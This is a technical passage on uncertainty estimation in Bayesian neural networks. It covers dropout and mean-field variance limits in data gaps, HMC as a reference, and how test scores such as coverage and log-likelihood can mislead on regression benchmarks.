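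Some disagreement between chains may reflect separate peaks in the posterior rather than failed sampling. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found substantial differences between chains' predictions in a well-calibrated model, and argues that a convergence measure should not penalise them, because sampling works by visiting different peaks. It recommends checking each chain, and each layer's weights, separately. Neal takes the stricter position that it is not valid to combine runs that each stay within one isolated peak.

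Pooled chains may well give calibrated predictions, but they can still give the wrong posterior variance, because they weight each peak by the number of chains that landed on it rather than by its posterior probability. Suppose one peak holds 90% of the posterior probability and predicts 0, and another holds 10% and predicts 1. The correct epistemic variance between them is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If half the chains end up on each peak, the pooled variance is 0.25.

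### How far to trust it as a reference

No diagnostic can rule out a region that none of the chains found. Izmailov and colleagues note that such a region could, in principle, hold most of the posterior probability. Chains can miss regions because their moves, though long, still follow continuous paths over the surface. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a local method, efficient within a basin but unreliable at moving between basins separated by high barriers.

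The 91% figure comes from test images much like the training images. In regression, people mostly want epistemic uncertainty at inputs unlike the training data, where the posterior constrains the function least and the chains can differ most. R-hat should therefore be computed at those inputs too, for instance in the middle of a gap in the training data.

Izmailov and colleagues compared one chain's predictions with those of the other two combined, which shows how much the HMC reference itself varies between runs. The two sets of predictions agreed on the class for 94.0% of ordinary test images and 86.0% of artificially corrupted ones. The average total variation distance between their predicted probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.074 on ordinary images and 0.133 on corrupted ones. A deep ensemble's distance from HMC was 0.115 and 0.220, respectively. The difference between HMC runs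 can thus be a large fraction of a faster method's apparent error, so a fair comparison reports both.

For small networks, Foong and colleagues found that HMC closely matched the Gaussian process limit. This is independent evidence that HMC worked, because the Gaussian process calculation involves no chains that could get stuck. The check is practical for regression networks with one or two hidden layers and Gaussian noise, for which long HMC runs are also feasible.

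## Uncertainty in gaps between the data and outside their range

If an engineer has tested metal parts 1 to 2 mm thick and parts 8 to 10 mm thick, but none in between, many different curves fit both groups and differ in the middle. A regression network trained on these tests should therefore be less certain about a 5 mm part than about a 9 mm one. This extra epistemic variance in a gap between well-sampled regions is called in-between uncertainty. Researchers can test for it by training a network on two clusters of inputs and comparing its epistemic variance between the clusters with its epistemic variance inside them.

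*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong et al., 2019) compares inference methods on a noisy sine wave observed in two separate stretches. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units and used the true noise level. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave an uncertainty band that was narrow at the data and wider in the gap. With a mean-field Gaussian approximation, the band was about as wide in the gap as at the data. A Gaussian with full covariance between the weights gave a band that widened in the gap but was slightly too wide at the data. All the methods used the same network, so the mean-field band failed to widen because of the approximation, not the model.

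### Why dropout's variance cannot peak in a gap

Foong and colleagues give a short proof of this failure for dropout in their longer paper on expressiveness. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs.

1. The output is f(x) = b + Σ zᵢwᵢhᵢ(x). Here hᵢ(x) = max(0, uᵢx + vᵢ) is the activation of hidden unit i, wᵢ is its outgoing weight, and zᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.
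2. Dropout leaves uᵢ and vᵢ alone, so at a given x every hᵢ(x) is a fixed number and only the zᵢ are random.
3. The zᵢ are independent, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances: Var(f(x)) = Σ cᵢhᵢ(x)², where cᵢ = p(1 − p)wᵢ².
4. Each hᵢ(x)² is zero until the unit switches on and then rises as a parabola. Such a curve is convex, which means that a straight line joining two points on it never passes below it.
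5. Multiplying convex functions by non-negative numbers and adding them gives another convex function, so Var(f(x)) is convex.

Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. So if the variance is small at both clusters, it is also small everywhere between them. The proof holds for any weights and any p, so changing the prior, the weight decay, the dropout rate or the optimiser cannot remove this limit.

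Dropout can make a network's output variance lowest in the middle of a gap between data clusters. Suppose the clusters are at x = −1 and x = 1, the network has two hidden units, max(0, x + 1) and max(0, 1 − x), and dropout gives each outgoing weight variance v. At x = 0 both activations are 1, so the output variance is 2v. At x = 1 one activation is 2 and the other is 0, so the output variance is 4v, and by symmetry it is also 4v at x = −1.

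Correlated weights escape the proof, because step 3 then gains cross terms that can be negative. Three units can show this. The combination max(0, x + 1) − 2max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) is a triangle that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. If one random number of variance v multiplies all three outgoing weights together, the function varies inside the gap and nowhere else. Independent weights with the same individual variances (v, 4v and v) behave very differently:

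| Variance of the output at | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units, independent weights | 4v | 2v | 4v | 9v |
| Three units, weights varying together | 0 | v | 0 | 0 |
| Three units, independent weights | 0 | v | 8v | 26v |

Foong and colleagues also argue in their workshop paper that mean-field inference fails because any weight uncertainty large enough to widen the band in the gap also disturbs the fit at the data, unless changes in other weights compensate. They tested this by training a ReLU network normally, fixing its hidden layer, and doing exact Bayesian regression on the output weights alone. The resulting posterior includes the correlations between weights that mean-field inference omits, and its variance rose in the gap.

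A convex variance can be correct. The exact variance of the line model is convex because a straight line cannot bend between two observations. The exact posterior of a ReLU network includes functions that do bend there.

If dropout also acts on the inputs, the variance need not be convex, but Foong and colleagues proved that the variance at the origin still cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround the origin. Most people standardise their inputs, which puts the origin at the average input. When the data form two clusters of similar size, the average input is in the middle of the gap, so this limit applies there.

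### The limit for a mean-field Gaussian

In Bayes by Backprop the incoming weights are uncertain as well, so the activations are no longer fixed numbers and the variance can have a modest peak. How modest depends on a second theorem, again for one hidden layer of ReLU units. Take two points on opposite sides of the origin, on a line that passes through it. At every point of that line closer to the origin than both,

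Var(f) in the middle ≤ Var(f) at one end + Var(f) at the other end

The same bound holds on a line perpendicular to the plane where one input is zero, with distance measured from that plane instead of from the origin. If the standard deviation is 0.05 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.07 midway between them, however wide the gap.

The proof splits the variance into a part from the outgoing weights, which is convex by the argument above, and a part from the incoming weights. Along such a line, each hidden unit's contribution to the second part increases as the unit's average input increases, and it is at least as large on the side where that input is higher as at the mirror-image point on the other side. Its value between the two ends is therefore no greater than its value at one of them. Summing over the units gives the bound.

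The theorem depends only on the family of distributions, so it covers IVON and probabilistic backpropagation as well as Bayes by Backprop. To check that neither this family nor the dropout family contained a better solution, Foong and colleagues trained 50-unit networks directly to match a target variance with a peak in the gap, instead of maximizing the ELBO. Both approximations gave too little variance in the middle of the gap and too much outside it, and the dropout network's variance was almost constant.

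Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, accepts the proofs but thinks they matter less than they seem to. The mean-field bound applies to regression, not classification, and holds only on certain lines, which change if the inputs are shifted or rotated. It also weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. For a whole box around the origin, the bound is the sum of the variances at all the corners. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, and for photographs, which have far more dimensions, the bound rules out almost nothing.

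The objection is weaker for regression with only a few inputs. Foong and colleagues also placed pairs of data clusters at random in five dimensions, where the line between the clusters may not meet the theorem's conditions. Exact inference in the wide-network limit gave higher variance between the clusters, but the mean-field and dropout networks were often more confident there than at the data.

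### What a second hidden layer makes possible

Neither limit applies to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that for any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function on a bounded region, some mean-field ReLU network with two hidden layers matches both as closely as desired. The same is true of dropout at any rate between 0 and 1.

The mean-field construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. The earlier layers have almost no weight uncertainty, so they act as an ordinary network that can approximate any continuous function.

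- The first unit computes g(x) minus the lowest value of g, which is never negative, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged. Its outgoing weight is fixed at 1, and the output bias adds the lowest value back.
- The second unit computes √h(x). Its outgoing weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds nothing to the mean and exactly h(x) to the variance.

Dropout cannot give a weight a mean of zero and a variance of one, so the dropout version of the construction uses a pair of units that both compute a(x) and have outgoing weights of +1 and −1. Their contributions cancel if dropout keeps or drops both units, and a(x) or −a(x) remains if it drops only one. The pair's total contribution has mean zero and variance 2p(1 − p)a(x)², so choosing a(x) can give any variance function.

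Monte Carlo dropout on the inputs prevents a network of any depth from having a low standard deviation at two points where its mean predictions differ substantially. With a single input, the mask drops it with probability p, and the output then does not depend on x. If the standard deviation of the predictions is below ε at two points, the mean predictions there can differ by at most 2ε√(2/p). At p = 0.1, a network whose mean prediction changes by 1 between two points must have a standard deviation of at least 0.11 at one of them, even with thousands of exact measurements at both.

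The positive result covers only the mean and variance at each input separately. It does not cover how the outputs at different inputs vary together, or whether training will find such a network.

### What training finds

Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 ReLU units per layer on two clusters of two-dimensional inputs, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They measured an overconfidence ratio at 300 points along the line through both clusters. This ratio is the standard deviation from the wide-network Gaussian process divided by the standard deviation from the method under test. A perfect method would have a ratio of 1 everywhere, and a ratio of 10 means the variance is 100 times too small.

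Foong and colleagues trained mean-field and dropout networks with one to ten hidden layers, each for 100,000 steps on the full dataset. The dropout rate was 0.05, and they derived the weight decay from the prior. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to check the Gaussian process, with 250,000 samples for one hidden layer and a million for two. For deeper networks, they could not be sure that the sampler had converged.

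With one and two layers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo agreed closely with the Gaussian process. Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the data clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Adding layers did not fix this.

The factor of ten depends on the prior. In this experiment, the prior standard deviation of the function at the data was between 10 and 15, so the exact posterior could become very wide in the gap. With a narrower prior, both methods were less overconfident between the clusters and more underconfident at the data, particularly in deep networks. The uncertainty band had the wrong shape under both priors.

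Two-layer networks can represent higher uncertainty in the gaps between data, so poor optimization might explain why training fails to find it. To test this, Foong and colleagues started from a good solution, which they obtained by training two-layer networks for 50,000 steps to match the mean and variance of the Gaussian process directly. They then shifted the objective gradually to the ELBO, or to the dropout loss, and trained on that alone for another 100,000 steps. The in-between uncertainty disappeared again, and they concluded that the objective was at least part of the cause.

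The form of the ELBO may explain this. No training point lies in the gap, so the variance there doesn't affect the likelihood term. Only the KL term could make a wide band score better, and it compares distributions over weights, not over functions. The construction for two layers needs nearly fixed weights in its early layers. A weight whose standard deviation is a hundredth of the prior's adds about 4 to the KL term, and a layer connecting 50 units to 50 others has 2,500 weights. If most of them had to be that precise, the KL term would grow by thousands, with no improvement in the likelihood term to offset it.

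Depth can increase a trained mean-field network's uncertainty in gaps between the data. Farquhar trained mean-field networks with 100 units per layer on 1,500 points of a sine curve, split between two clusters. Networks with one hidden layer showed little uncertainty between the clusters, while those with three showed a clear bulge in uncertainty there, though a smaller one than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave. Farquhar tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to find the right balance between prior and data, but someone who doesn't already know how much uncertainty to expect in the gap has no obvious way of choosing the temperature.

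### Choosing which ship data to label

Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to choose its training data. The model is first trained on a few labelled examples. The unlabelled example with the most uncertain prediction is then labelled and added to the training set, the model is retrained, and the process repeats. If the uncertainty is informative, the model should learn faster than one trained on randomly chosen examples.

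Foong and colleagues tested this on the Naval dataset, which has 11,934 records from ship propulsion systems with 14 inputs each. They chose it because active learning with approximate Bayesian networks had already failed on it, so it is not typical. Most of its variation lies along a single direction, so many points lie roughly between others.

Each run began with five random points and added 50 more, one at a time, always the point with the highest predictive variance. The networks had 50 units per layer and were retrained from scratch after each addition. Foong and colleagues left out Hamiltonian Monte Carlo because it would have taken too long to converge 50 times, and used the matching Gaussian process instead. The table gives the root-mean-square error on held-out data after the last addition, averaged over 20 random seeds. The outcomes have unit variance, so always predicting the average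 would give an error of about 1.

| Method and choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, most uncertain | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
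| Dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Choosing points by uncertainty, rather than at random, cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three or more. It gave the mean-field network with one hidden layer six times the error of random choice, barely better than predicting the average. Among the networks, only dropout with three hidden layers improved, with an error of 0.38 against 0.43 for random choice. The differences for networks with four hidden layers are within the noise.

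The records form clusters, and plots of the chosen points show that the mean-field network picked none from the clusters closest to the origin. Even after 50 additions, its uncertainty was lowest at clusters near the origin that it had never sampled and highest at distant clusters that it had sampled heavily, as expected from the variance bound. The dropout network kept returning to clusters it had already sampled because, as in the one-weight model, its variance there did not fall as data accumulated. The Gaussian process chose points from the corners of every cluster.

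Farquhar warns that active learning experiments can mislead for reasons unrelated to the quality of the posterior, for example because deliberately chosen training points are not a fair sample of the data. The same problem affects the Gaussian process, which still gained a lot from active learning. The Naval result is therefore good evidence that exact inference would have helped here and that the approximations lost the benefit. It is less clear how often this happens on other datasets.

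### Dropout and Bayes by Backprop on simple curves

A more recent test covers both the gap and the region outside the data. Djupskås and colleagues, whose paper appeared in December 2025, generated data from

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²

with random coefficients r₀, r₁ and r₂, and left out every point with x between −0.5 and 0.5. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network sampled with the No-U-Turn method both widened in the gap and beyond the outermost points. Dropout's band stayed about the same width everywhere.

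The dropout network's mean prediction improved with more data, including in the gap, but the shape of its uncertainty band did not. At a noise level of 0.2, the band widened everywhere but stayed flat. In a two-dimensional version with a circular hole in the training data, the dropout network's errors were large inside the hole, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere.

These dropout networks had two hidden layers, so the convexity theorem does not apply to them and they could in principle have shown a peak. The experiment is limited by the mismatch between the dropout network's ReLU units and the sampled network's tanh units, and by its small layers, which had only 32 units in the one-dimensional tests and 124 in the two-dimensional one. Djupskås and colleagues also tuned their settings once and then kept them, with the dropout rate at 0.15 regardless of the amount of data or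 noise. They call for further experiments before anyone rejects dropout entirely. They conclude only that dropout's estimates "may not be as reliable" as those of traditional Bayesian methods in the abstract of the version published in January 2026.

Goan and Fookes had earlier compared Bayes by Backprop, dropout and a Gaussian process on three toy curves from well-known papers. Their networks had two hidden ReLU layers and a mixture prior. Bayes by Backprop gave reasonable bands among the training points, but outside them its variance was far below the Gaussian process's. The mean-field variance in the line model was also too low there. Dropout's band usually widened outside the data but was needlessly wide among the training points. Goan and Fookes did little tuning and thought that dropout in particular might improve with more tuning. Their Gaussian process had a general-purpose kernel,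 so it is not the exact posterior of either network.

Dropout's band widened outside the data in one study and stayed flat in the other. The formula for one hidden layer may explain both results. In the example with two units, the variance is 4v at x = 1 and 16v at x = 3, because a ReLU unit's activation keeps growing as x moves further into the unit's active range. How fast the band widens outside the data depends on the fitted weights and the dropout rate, which differ between networks and curves. With the same weights and dropout rate, the variance at x = 3 would be just as large if there were plenty of data there.

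This growth far from the data is a property of ReLU networks in general. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) points out that the variance of a finite Bayesian ReLU network grows with the square of the distance from the data, so the standard deviation grows only linearly. To fix the resulting overconfidence, the paper adds to the trained network a particular Gaussian process, built from infinitely many ReLU units, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. This leaves the predictions near the data unchanged. Neither rate guarantees that the error bars are wide enough. If the true function is a cubic, the error of a straight-line extrapolation grows with the cube of the distance, which is faster than either standard deviation.

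### Pooling runs and other repairs

The simplest fix is to train several networks from different random seeds and pool their predictions. Djupskås and colleagues did this with dropout networks on 50 data points, and the pooled uncertainty band widened in the gap and outside the data, much like the bands from the Gaussian process and the sampled network. The pooled variance is the average variance within a run plus the variance of the runs' mean predictions. For example, suppose every run has a standard deviation of 0.10 everywhere, and the standard deviation of the runs' means is 0.02 at the data and 0.40 in the gap. The pooled standard deviation is then 0.10 at the data and 0.41 in the gap.

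The shape of the pooled band comes almost entirely from disagreement between runs, and dropout adds a roughly constant amount. Pooled networks trained without dropout came even closer to the shape of the Bayesian bands. Such a pool is in effect a deep ensemble, which needs a full training run for every member.

Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the benefit to the many separate peaks of a network's posterior. A variational approximation usually settles around one peak and misses the uncertainty from the others. Runs from different seeds may reach those other peaks. In small networks this cannot be the whole explanation, because the full-covariance Gaussian in the sine-wave test had only one peak and its predictive uncertainty still widened in the gap.

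Pooling separately trained networks may also fail in gaps between the data, where it is most needed. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) reports that the spread between networks grew beyond the outer edge of the data, but hardly at all where whole clusters were missing from the training set. It attributes this to networks behaving almost linearly where they have no data. Outside the data, small differences in slope at the edge make the networks' predictions diverge, but in a gap the data on both sides constrain them. Anyone who pools runs should therefore check the spread in a real gap before relying on it.

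The linearised Laplace approximation is a good alternative for small networks. It starts from an ordinary trained network and treats the output as a linear function of small changes in the weights. The epistemic variance at x is then gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and Σ is the inverse of a matrix that combines the prior with the gradients at all the training points. Σ keeps every correlation between weights, like the exact covariance matrix in the line model. Inverting the matrix takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of weights, so the method suits networks with hundreds or a few thousand weights. In the sine-wave test, the method's band widened in the gap, as the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo band did.

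The workshop paper by Foong and colleagues also compared methods on standard regression datasets, using a split designed to expose gaps. They sorted the records by one input, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest, then repeated this for every input. On two of the datasets, energy and naval, mean-field networks did about as badly as ordinary networks with weight decay. Their average log-likelihood per test point was dozens to hundreds of units below that of linearised Laplace. For scale, a true value about 14 predicted standard deviations from the prediction lowers the log-likelihood by about 100 units. On ordinary random splits, mean-field and linearised Laplace were the two best methods, so a random split would not have revealed the problem.

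Other researchers have changed the approximating distribution. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) adds structure to the dropout distribution, and its uncertainty rose between two clusters of data. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) defines the approximation over functions instead of weights. On Foong and colleagues' two-dimensional problem, this method recovered high uncertainty in the gap, while mean-field and dropout did not. Both methods can therefore raise uncertainty in gaps, but each result is a single demonstration by the method's inventors and does not establish how reliably the method does so.

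## Testing the uncertainty estimates against actual error

An engineer who needs to know how far off a prediction might be has to compare the stated uncertainty with the errors on data the network has not seen. Researchers use about five scores for this, and each can look good even when the uncertainty estimates are wrong.

### The scores and their blind spots

Take a test set of M pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Write ŷᵢ for the mean prediction and vᵢ for the total predictive variance, which is the epistemic variance plus the noise variance. The root-mean-square error is

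RMSE = √((1/M) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²)

It contains no vᵢ, so it measures accuracy and nothing about uncertainty.

The test log-likelihood is the average log density that the model gave to the outcomes that occurred. For a normal predictive distribution it is

LL = (1/M) Σ [−½ log(2πvᵢ) − (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/(2vᵢ)]

A small variance raises the log-likelihood when the error is small and lowers it sharply when the error is large, so a few bad points can dominate the average. The average also depends on the units of the outcome. Switching from centimetres to millimetres lowers it by log 10, or 2.3, so log-likelihoods are comparable only within one dataset. With sampled networks, many people replace the single normal density with the average of T normal densities, one centred on each network's output. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) does this with 10,000 dropout passes.

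Coverage is the share of outcomes inside the 95% interval, which is ŷᵢ ± 1.96√vᵢ for a normal predictive distribution. It should be reported with the average interval width, because very wide intervals cover everything. Coverage is also noisy on small test sets. With 51 test points, a tenth of the Boston Housing data, the coverage of a perfect method has a standard error of three percentage points. Calibration error is the average of |p̂ − p| over several interval levels, where p is the nominal level and p̂ is the actual coverage. A score of zero is perfect, and a method whose intervals contain no outcomes scores about 0.5.

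Coverage averages over all inputs, so intervals that are too wide for some inputs can offset intervals that are too narrow for others. To detect this, one can sort the test points by predicted spread, split them into groups, and check that √(mean of vᵢ) agrees with the RMSE in each group. Each group needs many points, since an RMSE from 50 points is uncertain by about 10%.

Rank correlation (Spearman's) measures only whether points with larger spreads tend to have larger errors, so multiplying every spread by ten leaves it unchanged. Even a perfect method cannot reach a correlation of 1, because errors are random. If one point's true standard deviation is twice another's, its error is larger only about 70% of the time. Eidi, Jigjid and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures*, use a related method called sparsification. They remove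 the most uncertain predictions step by step, plot the average error of those that remain, and measure the area between this curve and the curve from removing the largest errors first. An area of zero means that the uncertainty ranks the errors perfectly.

A small example shows how the scores come apart. Suppose half of the test points (region A) have normal errors with standard deviation 0.5, and the other half (region B) have errors with standard deviation 1.5. Four models make the same mean predictions, with an RMSE of 1.12, and state different spreads:

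| Stated spread in A and B | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width | Log-likelihood | Larger spread goes with larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 (correct) | 95% | 3.92 | −1.28 | 80% of pairs |
| 0.17 and 0.5 (a third of correct) | 49% | 1.31 | −4.18 | 80% of pairs |
| 1.12 in both | 93% | 4.38 | −1.53 | no ranking |
| 1.5 and 0.5 (swapped) | 74% | 3.92 | −3.05 | 20% of pairs |

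The last column compares one point from each region. The constant spread looks nearly right on overall coverage alone, although it covers almost every outcome in A and only 86% in B.

### Leaving out the noise

The most common mistake in these tests is to build the interval from the epistemic variance alone. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the epistemic standard deviation is 0.2, and both estimates are correct. The total standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.54, so the correct 95% interval is ±1.06. Using only the epistemic part gives ±0.39, which covers 53% of outcomes, and lowers the log-likelihood from −0.80 to −2.93. More data makes the mistake worse, because the epistemic part shrinks and the noise does not. At an epistemic standard deviation of 0.05, the log-likelihood is −48, even though the network has become more accurate.

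*A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, for dropout networks on simulated spatial data, intervals based on the epistemic variance alone were narrow and covered too few outcomes. Adding a fixed noise variance improved the intervals, and a noise variance that the network learned for each input gave the best trade-off between width and coverage.

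Leaving out observation noise probably also explains some alarming published scores. In *Comparison of Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Learning in Time Series Regression*, Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro (2022) forecast air pollution in Beijing with small networks. They trained with mean squared error and used a loss with a noise output only for a baseline, so the spreads of the other methods would have come from sampling alone. Their score is a negative log-likelihood without the constants, so lower is better. It averages log v + (y − ŷ)²/v, where ŷ is the predicted mean and v the predicted variance.

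| Method | Mean squared error | Reported score | Score with one constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.37 | 29.71 | 0.01 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.38 | 4.38 | 0.03 |
| Ensemble | 0.36 | 1.86 | −0.02 |
| Baseline with noise output | 0.45 | 5.57 | 0.20 |

The last column is log(MSE) + 1, the score from setting every variance equal to the mean squared error. Bayes by Backprop predicted about as accurately as the ensemble but scored far worse because its uncertainty estimates were far too small. The baseline also scored badly, so training a noise output on the same data as the mean does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates. Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro also checked whether errors rose with the estimated uncertainty. In these networks, errors rose only unevenly for the ensemble and did not rise for dropout, Bayes by Backprop or the baseline.

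When the noise variance is unknown, it can be estimated from the residuals. *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) subtracts the average epistemic variance from the variance of the training residuals, then adds this noise estimate to each prediction's epistemic variance. The subtraction is right for held-out data, where a residual contains both noise and the model's own error. For training data in a linear regression, the average epistemic variance should be added instead, because the line was fitted to those same points and the residuals are too small. Held-out residuals are therefore safer.

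When the prediction interval includes the noise, coverage is a weak test of the epistemic part, a problem that also makes the dropout rate hard to tune. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the correct epistemic standard deviation is 0.2, doubling the epistemic variance raises coverage only from 95% to about 96%. A test set of 100 outcomes is too small to detect that change, because its coverage has a standard error of about two percentage points. Testing the epistemic part directly requires simulated data with a known curve, repeated measurements that average out the noise, or a noise-free simulator.

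### When the wrong posterior gets the better score

Yao and colleagues ran the comparison that best separates the quality of the inference from the quality of the model. Every method used the true noise level and the same network, which had one hidden layer of 50 units. As a reference, they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for 50,000 iterations of 100 leapfrog steps, discarded the first 40,000 iterations and kept every twentieth sample of the rest. They ran each method with 20 random restarts and kept the run with the best validation log-likelihood.

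In the matched problem, the curve is −(1 + x) sin(1.2x), with noise of standard deviation 0.2. There are 80 training points with |x| between 2 and 6, and just two between −2 and 2. The 200 test points spread over the whole range, so about a third fall where there are almost no training data.

| Matched problem | RMSE | Log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
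| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.85 | −1.40 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.33 | −41.12 | 0.46 | 1.67 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.45 | −5.99 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | −6.65 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 2.92 | −106.78 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

The intervals from Bayes by Backprop are nearly as wide on average as the reference's, but they miss more than half of the outcomes because their centres are wrong, as the RMSE shows. Yao and colleagues restarted Bayes by Backprop from the average of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples and got similar results, so an unlucky starting point was not the reason. The intervals from probabilistic backpropagation include almost no epistemic uncertainty. They average 0.81 wide, and noise alone would give a width of 0.78.

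Even the reference covers 86% rather than 95%. The sampling isn't necessarily at fault, because exact Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average over curves drawn from the prior, and this test uses a single curve that the experimenters chose.

The ranking changes on the mismatched problem, the cubic curve with a gap in the middle.

| Mismatched problem | RMSE | Log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width |
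|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.18 | −0.42 | 1.00 | 3.09 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.26 | −0.45 | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | −0.33 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Ensemble | 0.14 | −0.27 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 0.12 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 2.01 |

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so no method could have an RMSE of 0.12 against noisy outcomes, and the test points must have been on the noise-free curve. The noise band alone is 1.96 wide and contains almost all of these points, so every method covers 100% of them and coverage cannot be used to compare the methods. The log-likelihood does differ between methods, but it is higher for those that add least to the noise band. Dropout therefore scored higher than the reference without being closer to the posterior. Bayes by Backprop did not score higher, because its intervals were slightly wider than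 the reference's on average.

### The UCI regression benchmarks

Most published comparisons on real data use small regression problems from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), such as predicting house prices in Boston, the strength of concrete and the drag of yachts. José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams set the protocol in 2015, using networks with one hidden layer, usually of 50 units, random splits into training and test data, and RMSE and log-likelihood as the scores.

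Under this protocol, Gal and Ghahramani reported that dropout beat both probabilistic backpropagation and an earlier variational method on nearly every dataset, with the exception of RMSE on Yacht. Some of the gain is unrelated to uncertainty, because dropout also limits overfitting, its original purpose. On Boston Housing, dropout had a median RMSE of 2.68, compared with 3.07 for the same network with its dropout rate set to zero.

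The original dropout networks trained for only 40 passes through the data, because the protocol compared methods at equal training time. Later papers trained their own methods to convergence but quoted the 40-pass dropout figures as the baseline. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, reran dropout for 4,000 passes and chose the dropout rate and noise precision on validation data. On the Energy dataset, the RMSE fell from 1.66 to 0.54 and the log-likelihood rose from −1.99 to −1.21. The retrained baseline matched or beat several methods that earlier papers had reported as better than dropout. Mukhoti and colleagues describe it as second only to one rival on the remaining datasets, which slightly overstates the result, since their own table has a second method ahead of it on Energy and Protein and a sampling method ahead on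 Yacht. Gal has a stake in dropout, but that doesn't affect the point about unequal training.

These log-likelihoods contain little information about epistemic uncertainty. A model that gives every test point the same variance, equal to its mean squared error, has a log-likelihood of −1.42 − log(RMSE). The last column shows this value, calculated from the tuned dropout RMSE.

| Dataset | Dropout, 40 passes | Dropout, 4,000 passes and tuned | RMSE of tuned dropout | Same RMSE, one constant variance |
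|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.46 | −2.40 | 2.90 | −2.48 |
| Concrete | −3.04 | −2.93 | 4.82 | −2.99 |
| Energy | −1.99 | −1.21 | 0.54 | −0.80 |
| Power Plant | −2.80 | −2.80 | 4.01 | −2.81 |
| Protein | −2.89 | −2.87 | 4.27 | −2.87 |
| Wine | −0.93 | −0.93 | 0.62 | −0.94 |
| Yacht | −1.55 | −1.25 | 0.67 | −1.02 |

The constant variance has an advantage because it uses the test error itself, and the formula treats the average over splits as a single split. Even so, dropout's input-dependent spread improved on the constant by at most 0.01 on Power Plant, Protein and Wine. It helped slightly on Boston and Concrete and was worse than the constant on Energy and Yacht. Ranking methods by these numbers mostly ranks them by accuracy and by how well their noise levels were set.

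Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on five of the datasets (Concrete, Yacht, Boston, Energy and Naval), with 20 random splits of each into 90% training and 10% test data. It generally had the best RMSE and log-likelihood, often by a wide margin. On Boston, two methods that build an approximate posterior from the path of ordinary training had slightly lower RMSE but clearly worse log-likelihood. This is good evidence that near-exact inference predicts well on small regression problems, but the experiment did not include dropout or Bayes by Backprop. Comparing the results with those of Mukhoti and colleagues would also be unfair, because the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks had a second output that let the noise vary with the input, while the dropout networks used one noise level per dataset.

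Later results on ordinary test data are mixed for dropout. In a housing-price example in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025), dropout's 95% intervals covered 94.7% of outcomes, so its intervals are not always too narrow. Its calibration error was 0.032, compared with 0.087 for the paper's proposed method. On depth estimation from images, *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports that dropout covered 70% of outcomes within one standard deviation, 90% within two and 96.5% within three, compared with 68%, 95% and 99.7% for normal errors. Coverage was therefore about right within one standard deviation, but outcomes beyond three were about 13 times too common. The correlation between dropout's estimated uncertainty and its error was at most 0.26.

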